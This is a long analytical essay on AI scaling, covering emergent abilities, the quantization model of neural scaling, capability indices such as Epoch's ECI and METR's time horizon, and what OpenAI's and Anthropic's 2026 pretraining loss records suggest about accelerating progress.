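Wei's team had anticipated part of the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already falling in small models whose scores were flat. But they couldn't use this to predict the scale at which scores would start to rise sharply.

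In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mix of English and Chinese text and plotted their test scores against pretraining loss. Models with equal loss scored about equally, whatever their size. Scores on eight of the twelve tests improved from the start. Scores on the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of mathematics problems, stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the exams, the threshold also appeared when the team used a continuous score, the probability that the model assigned to the correct option. The 2.2 threshold applies only to their text and tokens, and the team warns that further thresholds may not exist at larger scales.

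Some jumps also have a structural cause. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can't solve at all without a minimum number of layers, under any scoring method.

Chance also affects whether a model of a given size learns a task. Scaling studies usually train one model of each size, so in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting points. The models learned addition on numbers of up to 35 digits, and the team tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, with little in between. The split remained when the team used a continuous score based on the model's worst loss on any token. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually,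 while the most common result jumped. Someone who trained one model per size could therefore see either a smooth trend or a sudden gain.

The team found a similar split when it partly reset and retrained Qwen2.5, an open language model, 80 times on a mixture containing 10% exam questions. Runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter version fell into two groups, whereas the 1.5-billion-parameter version learned the format every time.

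In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied such jumps in Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. They used five model sizes, with ten random starts each. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed tiny and then shot up between one saved copy and the next. All ten models learned the task at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller ones never did. When the team transplanted the attention patterns of 16 heads from the copy saved just after a jump into the one saved just before it, the earlier copy gained most of the skill, which a scoring rule can't explain.

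### How abrupt skills add up to a smooth curve

If skills really do arrive suddenly, the smooth loss curve needs an explanation. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that predicting text requires a huge number of separate skills or facts, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. They also assume that frequency follows a power law, so that the fraction of predictions needing the k-th quantum is

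p_k ∝ 1 / k^(α + 1)

Suppose that each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever a prediction needs it. After a model has learned n of them, its reducible loss is proportional to the combined frequency of all those it still lacks:

p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + p_(n+3) + … ≈ constant / n^α

That is a power law in the number of quanta. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, so loss follows a power law in parameters with exponent α.

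If α = 0.4 and a model has learned 100 quanta, about one prediction in 2,000 needs the next quantum. Learning it makes the loss on those predictions drop suddenly, but removes only 0.4% of the total reducible loss, too little to notice on a chart.

Michaud's team built a dataset that met these assumptions. It had 500 subtasks, with frequencies set by α = 0.4. Each subtask was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order from most to least common, and the average loss fell as a power law.

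Real language fits the theory less neatly. In the Pythia models, loss on most individual tokens fell at several model sizes instead of in a single drop. Michaud's team can account for this by assuming that most predictions draw on many quanta, but admits that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. The team also grouped 10,000 predictions by the parameters they relied on and compared the group sizes with the frequencies the theory requires. The measured slope was −1.24 against an expected −1.08, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so this was a weak test.

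If a quantum needs a fixed number of examples, the model predicts a data exponent of α / (α + 1), which is always smaller than the parameter exponent α. The corrected Chinchilla fit has a parameter exponent of 0.35, which implies 0.26 for data, but the fitted value is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) offers an alternative, the Domino model, in which the time to reach the n-th skill grows in proportion to n. The exponents for model size and training time are then equal, which is closer to the Chinchilla result, although the Domino model fails in other cases.

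Newer work drops the assumption that frequency alone determines the order in which a network learns skills. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, argue that a network next learns whichever available skill has the highest ratio of frequency to difficulty, and that mastering one skill can make another easier. In their experiment with 64 parity tasks, the average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical task. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, separated an English language model's loss into groups of examples that improved together and found breakthroughs throughout training. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power-law frequencies from a theory of how data is structured, but suggests that networks learn many quanta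 gradually and in parallel.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quantization model to argue that repeating text can't supply rare skills that the text doesn't contain, so the benefit of a larger model depends on having more unique text. If the quantization model is even roughly right, a company that buys more chips without getting more unique text would gain less than the compute curve predicts.

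### Pricing the next model

An investor who needs only a loss forecast can largely ignore skills that appear suddenly, but most investors need to know what the model will be able to do.

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 simple tasks in nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Skills appeared in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and composite skills usually appeared after their component skills. A developer may therefore have a fair idea of which skill will appear next without knowing how much compute it will take.

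Forecasts of individual scores are less dependable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, and *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) warns that a trend seen in one training set-up may not hold in another. But in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Hu, Pan and colleagues trained a network to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks and cut the average error from 3.6 percentage points with standard curves to 2.

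For a long task, though, even 2 percentage points matter a lot. A company that forecasts 95% accuracy per step would expect a 36% success rate on a 20-step task. If the true accuracy is 93%, the success rate is 23%, and if it is 97%, the success rate is 54%. The weaker model might be unsaleable for the job and the stronger one a good product, even with almost the same training cost and loss.

The risk is smaller for a company that sells one model for thousands of uses, because its revenue averages over many skills, much as the loss does. It is greater when a few skills bring in most of the money, or when a customer builds a data centre around a single application. That customer's investment depends on when one particular jump happens, which cannot be predicted from the loss curve.

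## Whether the capabilities of released models have accelerated

People who want to know whether AI progress is speeding up usually use measures that average over many tasks and cover the finished product, because loss describes only the base model and forecasts for a single skill are often wrong. The two main measures in this debate are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and METR's time horizon, which expresses ability as the length of task a model can complete. Both rose faster after 2024, but people disagree about why and about whether the pace is still increasing.

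### What one ECI point and one doubling mean

No single benchmark covers several years of progress, because early models score near zero on a hard test and later ones near 100%. The ECI links tests together using item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare candidates who sat different papers. It estimates an ability θ for each model, together with a difficulty b and a steepness a for each test. Epoch AI gives the formula for a mathematics index that it placed on a matching scale:

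probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model answers a question correctly half the time when its ability equals the question's difficulty. Models can take different sets of tests, as long as the sets overlap enough.

The predictions depend only on a(θ − b), so Epoch AI could shift or stretch the scale without changing them. It fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. One ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models and doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of work or money. The scores are also imprecise, and GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 162 has a 90% interval from 159 to 165.

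To measure a model's time horizon, METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks, then gives the model the same tasks. It fits a similar curve, using the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes people two hours in minutes, and it will still fail some shorter ones. Analysts count progress in doublings, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty.

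### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, covered four measures. They were the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, the mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each:

| Curve | Score after t years | What happens to the pace |
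|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Stays constant |
| Two lines by model type | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Changes once, possibly with a jump |
| Line with an optional break | One line, or two that meet at the best-fitting date | Changes at most once |
| Logarithmic speed-up | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
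| Power of time | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

The "power of time" curve has nothing to do with the power law between compute and loss, since compute does not appear in it.

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI scored the curves on data they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured the curve's errors on later models, then added one more observation to the fitting data and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. Epoch AI chose the average error over the following six months as its main measure before comparing the curves. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress,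 and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

Three of the four measures had accelerated. Across those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. These forecasts had an advantage because they used Epoch AI's labels for which models were reasoning models, while the other curves used only dates and scores.

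A single straight line fit the WeirdML scores best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers had not aimed their RL at tasks that, like WeirdML's, allow few attempts and no tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, too little to reliably detect a break in the trend.

The date of the break is uncertain too. Epoch AI earlier estimated that growth in the ECI accelerated by 90% in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and that growth in the time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024.

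### Curves that agree now and diverge later

Epoch AI also removed observations, one at a time or in small blocks, to test whether a different curve would fit best. On individual measures, several accelerating curves fit nearly as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

To see why this matters for forecasts, suppose an index has risen by 28 points in two years. Three of the eight shapes can match that rise exactly and differ by only one point in between, which is less than the error on a typical ECI score.

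| Year | Straight line, 14t | Quadratic, 12t + t² | Hyperbola, 182t/(15 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 | 70 | 85 | 91 |
| 10 | 140 | 220 | 364 |

At year 2, nobody could choose between these curves from the scores alone. More data would help only slowly, since the line and the quadratic are still only three points apart at year 3. A company that orders a data centre at year 2 and opens it at year 5 faces forecasts 21 points apart, which is a year and a half of progress at the straight line's pace. The hyperbola becomes infinite in year 15, which no real index can do, so its values in the last few years before that are meaningless even if it fits well today.

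### The trends up to November 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated its two trend lines. The best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Extending the newer line to mid-November gives a score of about 168 for the next record-setting model, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174.

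Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November then gave Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released two days earlier, a score of 174. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The new score is six points above the line, or about five months ahead of schedule, and at the edge of the interval. A single result that high could be luck, or it could be the first sign of a second acceleration.

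Growth in METR's time horizon has sped up more clearly. METR (2026), which introduced a revised set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1, reported that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 in its original data. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year at the old rate and tenfold at the new one. The best public models now reach 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

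A jump between two successive models is a poor guide to the annual rate, even when it makes forecasts from the old trend look too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, made when the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after Opus 4.5's release, and the forecast then looked far too low. Yet it is close to METR's November figure of 27 hours, though the agreement may be accidental because the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

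### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Released models lag behind the ones that developers use themselves. Anthropic uses Epoch AI's method to calculate its own version of the index, the AECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few benchmarks link it to Epoch AI's data, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable. Fable 5.2 scores 179 on the AECI and 174 on the ECI.

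*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study in which a small METR team examined Anthropic's data on models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, between August and October 2026. The team's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models.

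METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but accepted that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The 80% estimate is based on redacted evidence. EconoTimes reported in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI had caused the gain.

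Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models' scores alone could also be explained by a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a class of model above its Opus line, with scores otherwise rising at the old pace. Mowshowitz argues that the newest internal models rule out this explanation. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

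A mixture of the two explanations remains possible. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong commenter redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the scores well. The slope was 1.69 times the old one when the commenter allowed ten weeks for researchers to make use of Mythos. The commenter guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice that old pace only recently. The error bars are wide enough that the break could be noise.

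### One speed-up at each company, or a new cause

nostalgebraist's suggestion that large-scale RL sped up OpenAI first and Anthropic later rests on the scores of each company separately. The industry's best score accelerated in 2024 because OpenAI's models did, and nostalgebraist sees no matching change in Anthropic's models until late 2025. If AI assistance had added a second acceleration to the first, the frontier should now be moving at four times its original pace. Instead, each company seems to have sped up once, by a factor of about two.

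Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check. Each rate below is calculated from only the first and last models in the period, using the September data and, for the newest models, the November scores. The GPT-6.2 Astra figure is approximate because Epoch AI reported only that the model roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

| Developer | First and last model | Period | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | March 2023 to August 2024 | 2 |
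| OpenAI | o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro | December 2024 to April 2026 | 14 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro to GPT-6.2 Astra | April to November 2026 | about 22 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | February 2024 to September 2025 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2 | September 2025 to November 2026 | 24 |

Anthropic's rate of improvement nearly doubled in late 2025, as nostalgebraist says. OpenAI's rate much more than doubled in 2024 on these figures, partly because GPT-4 was so far ahead of its time that OpenAI improved on it by only three points in the next seventeen months. OpenAI then gained almost 14 points in the four months between the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and o1.

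Anthropic's scores complicate the single-cause explanation. Its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025 and scored 7.5 points above the model Anthropic had released four months earlier. But Anthropic gained only about five more points over the next seven months, so its jump from reasoning came well before its slope steepened. nostalgebraist could reply that Anthropic increased its RL compute only later in the year, but outsiders can't verify this.

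If large-scale RL gave each company one lasting increase in pace, OpenAI should have continued at about 14 points a year after April 2026. Instead, it has gained about 12 points in less than seven months. Each score has an error of around three points, so the pace may not have changed. Still, the AI-assistance explanation, unlike nostalgebraist's, predicts a second acceleration at OpenAI, and OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall faster in 2026.

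METR's finding about compute rules out faster growth in Anthropic's training compute as the cause, but Anthropic could still have shifted a larger share of a steadily growing compute budget to RL. METR saw compute figures for each kind of training, so it may have ruled this out in the redacted part.

Evidence about researchers' work is mixed. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI would have to multiply researchers' labour by roughly ten to double overall progress. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiple of about twelve, but people are often poor judges of their own productivity. Hiring may also have contributed to any acceleration. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring, and another preferred an explanation that was redacted except for the words "non-AI factor".

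*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) cites OpenAI's figures as evidence against METR's conclusion. OpenAI's researchers had increased their use of coding tools and tokens about tenfold since July, and lines of code per contributor had risen about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. The extra code may add little, or OpenAI may lack the chips to run more experiments. If it lacks the chips, extra ones would be worth more to the company than its staff's productivity figures suggest.

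The acceleration may also prove temporary. Popst, commenting on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that the ECI accelerated at least 18 months before AI coding tools helped researchers, and that companies may have been scaling up expensive methods from a very low base, a source of growth that runs out. By November 2026, scores showed no sign of slowing down, but they had not clearly steepened again either. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, noted that an internal Anthropic model in Kaplan's December article scored 186.3 on the AECI, seven points above Fable 5.2. A commenter replied that a model continuing the pace from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would have reached 185 by mid-November, so the new model was about on trend. Continued research feedback should eventually push scores above that trend, but a few months is too short to expect a visible gap.

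### Problems with the measures

Because the ECI's units are arbitrary, a critic can ask whether "acceleration" means anything on it. If someone replaced every score by its exponential, a straight line would curve upwards, and taking logarithms would make it flatten. Abrupt breaks survive this objection better than gradual ones. If f is any smooth rescaling that keeps models in the same order, the new slope is

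d f(y)/dt = f′(y) × dy/dt

The score y is the same immediately before and after a break, so f′(y) is the same too and cancels when one slope is divided by the other. A break that doubles the slope therefore doubles it on any such scale, but a slow, steady acceleration can disappear when the scale changes. With only a dozen noisy scores, analysts can't easily tell a sharp break from a gradual bend.

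Benchmarks also favour tasks with answers that a computer can check. The three accelerating measures in Epoch AI's study cover mainly programming and mathematics, which suit RL well, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. METR's evidence from Anthropic has the same weakness. The mix of tasks matters even within programming. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the AECI gives more weight to agentic coding tasks, which may be why it sometimes moves differently from the ECI.

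Long time horizons are also harder to measure, because timing people on long tasks takes so many hours. Timing two skilled people on each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. If such estimates were twice the true times, the rise from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 would really have been to 13.5 hours, and the average doubling time over those 20 months would be 5.3 months instead of 4.2. That error is sizeable, but the doubling time would still be shorter than the original estimate of seven months.

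Progress can seem to stop when a benchmark saturates, meaning that models get nearly everything right. Suppose each new model improves by the same amount on the ability scale, enough to multiply its odds of success by 2.7. Successive models would score 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% on one benchmark. The first gain is 23 points and the last is 3, although ability rose equally each time. The "scaling wall" announced in a December 2025 paper is an example of this false plateau. The best ECI score rose from 155 that month to 174 less than a year later.

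On METR's tasks, saturation instead makes the time horizon estimates uncertain. Most of the tasks behind the original time horizon took people eight hours or less, according to a progress report by METR (2026). When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the estimated task length at which it succeeds half the time depends heavily on a few failures. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of METR's confidence interval was 4.4 times the central estimate. Adding longer tasks reduced this to 2.3 times, so the true horizon could still be more than one doubling above the estimate.

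Benchmark designers consider current models when they set new tests to replace old ones, and developers train models with current tests in mind. dprkay suggests that this could bias ECI-type scores towards straight lines, which would hide a real acceleration.

Even a perfectly measured benchmark trend might be a poor guide to ordinary work. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such extrapolations with data OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations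 implied.

Naam was testing horizons inferred from another index, so part of the gap may come from that conversion rather than from METR's measurements. The companies' work is also messier than METR's tasks, with unclear goals and results that are hard to check. The slower internal figures may be the better guide for a company deciding how many chips its customers will need, since they describe the kind of work those customers would pay for.

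## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining loss records show

Unlike the capability indices, pretraining loss leaves out the effects of RL and long reasoning. Companies rarely publish it because it shows competitors how good their methods are, but OpenAI released its record on 22 November 2026 and Anthropic followed on 4 December, both for safety reasons. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits for loss and to stop at each one until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough to go further. The records also matter to anyone buying chips, since loss is what scaling laws predict.

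### OpenAI's record

OpenAI measured 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed, held-out sample of its own code. The rounded values below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The values with three decimals come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on both companies' records.

| Model | Date | Loss on OpenAI's code |
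|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

These losses are low because code is more predictable than ordinary prose. GPT-4's loss is equivalent to choosing among about 2.5 equally likely tokens, and GPT-6.2 Astra's among about 2.1.

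Most of the improvement came at the beginning and end of the record. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older, and concludes that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

Pachocki writes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) reports that he also writes that AI has started to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms. He thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. This forecast involves AI speeding up its own development,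 which can't be predicted from the loss curve alone.

### The break in early 2026

Cotra, Denain and their METR colleague Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses, plotted against release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the unreleased model. Other fits give a ratio from 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's Swedish report on METR's work, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

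The earlier slope is hard to estimate precisely because it depends heavily on the oldest model. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by less than 0.01 over the next two years, from GPT-4 to o3.

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of slope. A released OpenAI model would enter Pachocki's 0.68 to 0.70 range in the spring of 2027 at the new pace, but not before the second half of 2029 at the old pace.

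When compute grows steadily, a fixed power law predicts that loss will fall by less each year. With a floor of 0.4, an exponent of 0.15 and compute growing fivefold a year, loss would fall from GPT-4's 0.91 by 0.11 in the first year and by only 0.05 in the fourth. OpenAI's loss did the opposite, barely moving for most of the period and then dropping quickly.

### What the fall would cost in compute

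How much compute would the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 have taken if OpenAI had never improved its methods? Under a fixed power law with an exponent of 0.15, the answer is

compute multiple = ((0.91 − E) / (0.76 − E))^(1/0.15)

where E is the floor. With a floor of 0.4, the reducible loss falls from 0.51 to 0.36, which takes about 10 times the compute. With a floor of 0.6, it falls from 0.31 to 0.16, which takes about 80 times.

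| Assumed floor | Compute multiple from 0.91 to 0.76 | Compute multiple from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 46 |
| 0.7 | 4,200 | out of reach |

OpenAI has not published a floor for this code. Pachocki acknowledges, as 杨 reports, that nobody knows the floor of such text, and argues that small reductions in loss mean more as models get closer to it. The floor must be below 0.732, the loss the unreleased model reached, but that doesn't rule out any row of the table. The exponent is also uncertain because it comes from experiments on other kinds of text. The corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.178 would lower the 10 to about 7 and the 80 to about 40.

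These multiples look less dramatic given the industry's growth. GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out three years and eight months apart. If compute had grown fivefold a year throughout, it would have increased about 365 times, enough to produce the whole fall in loss with a fixed training recipe, provided the loss floor is below about 0.65. Steady growth in compute could therefore account for OpenAI's total pretraining progress since GPT-4, but it would not explain why so much of that progress came in 2026.

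### Recovery from failed pretraining

Ordinary growth in compute is too slow to account for the 2026 drop in loss. GPT-5.5, released in April, had roughly the same loss as GPT-4.5, about 0.88. Reducing the loss from there to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 with a fixed recipe would take about 6 times the compute if the loss floor is 0.4 and about 36 times if it is 0.6. At fivefold annual growth, compute increases only 2.6 times in seven months.

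A company could still make such a jump if it had fallen behind and was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI did this after trying and failing to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, once pretraining worked again, OpenAI could apply the accumulated improvements and run a few larger training runs on chips it already had. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, which is long enough for a very large run, since outsiders usually estimate that one takes three or four months.

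Two years of unused growth at fivefold a year provides a reserve of 25 times the compute. That is more than the tenfold increase needed since GPT-4 if the floor is 0.4, but well short of the 80-fold increase needed if it is 0.6. Better methods would then have to make up the difference. gw presents this explanation as the null hypothesis against which others should be tested, and doesn't claim to have proved it.

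It is a good null hypothesis because it accounts for both the long flat stretch and the steep fall without requiring a change in how research works. However, GPT-4.5 shows that OpenAI could lower its loss with a larger model in early 2025, so the company may also have chosen to keep most of its models small and cheap to run, which would have left similar potential improvements unused.

If gw is right, the steep slope will last until the reserve runs out, and the loss will then fall only as fast as new chips and new ideas allow.

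OpenAI's unreleased model is weak evidence for either a slowdown or a further acceleration. Its loss is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, which is about ten weeks of progress on METR's steeper line, but that lead may reflect the usual delay between having a model and releasing it. Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238 in August and released one with almost the same loss, Fable 5.2, on 9 November, ten to fourteen weeks later.

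### Better methods, with or without help from AI

Better training methods could also produce a steep fall, but they would have had to improve much faster than usual. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of published recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as compute-efficient, and newer model designs and training procedures made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that pace, better methods alone would take more than three and a half years to produce a tenfold gain.

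The comparison is rough because Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model and compared benchmark scores rather than loss, which isn't comparable when the training data changes. A leading company's private methods may also improve faster than published ones. Their result still suggests looking at the training data. OpenAI measures its loss on code, so adding more or better code to the training text could lower that loss quickly without improving the model as much on other text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, cites adjusting the amount of code in the training mix as an example of unglamorous work that may still bring gains.

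AI systems may have helped to find the better methods. Pachocki says they already contribute ideas, but he doesn't quantify their share. In its study of Anthropic, METR tentatively credited AI assistance with most of the company's recent acceleration. But it also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it.

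The timing is evidence against AI assistance as the original cause of OpenAI's break. Pretraining, RL and testing all take time, so the methods behind models released in early 2026 date mostly from 2025, when the best public models could complete only tasks that take a person a few hours. AI assistance more plausibly explains the later part of the fall. It also implies a different future from gw's account, because feedback from AI-assisted research should keep the slope steep or make it steeper after the reserve of chips and ideas is used up.

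### Whether the measurement is at fault

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase warns that the published losses may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token covers more text and is harder to predict. A model no better than GPT-4 would then have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would therefore be a real improvement, and part of the flat stretch would be due to the tokenizer change.

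An uncorrected tokenizer change would make the early slope too shallow and so exaggerate the break. It would shift the losses of all models from GPT-4o onwards by the same proportion, so it couldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole graph is a measurement artefact. According to the blog, this is unlikely but possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that it held out only a small amount of data. A small sample makes each loss less certain. But OpenAI tested every model on the same text, so an unusually hard or easy sample would affect them all, and random error is unlikely to produce a steady decline across several models.

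A systematic bias is harder to rule out. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several ways a developer could make its loss look worse without harming the finished product, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or leaving the test text in a format unlike the training text. He worries that companies would do this to stay under a limit, but the same choices could also vary between generations of models for unrelated reasons. If OpenAI's recent base models finish pretraining in a state better suited to this test, part of the fall in loss would not reflect better prediction of text in general.

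### Anthropic's milder acceleration

Comparing OpenAI's record with Anthropic's helps separate causes specific to OpenAI from those that affect the whole industry. Anthropic's losses are much lower because it uses different test data, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, and only roughly.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
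| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

In an update to its November analysis, METR says Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. It attributes part of the difference to earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling, Techkoll reports.

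The evidence for any acceleration comes mainly from models that Anthropic has not released. From Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the loss fell by about 0.018 a year. From Mythos Preview in April 2026 to Fable 5.2 in November, it fell at a rate of about 0.022 a year, hardly any faster. (机器之心 dates Fable 5.2 to September, which would make the rate about 0.031, but Anthropic released it on 9 November.) The loss of Anthropic's internal models fell from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, a rate of 0.052 a year, but three months is a very short period for calculating a trend.

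This pattern fits gw's explanation fairly well. OpenAI, whose pretraining had stalled, shows a dramatic break, while Anthropic, which kept making progress, shows a slight one. If Anthropic's recent speed-up is real, however, OpenAI's recovery can't explain it, and better methods or AI assistance become more likely as a second cause at both companies.

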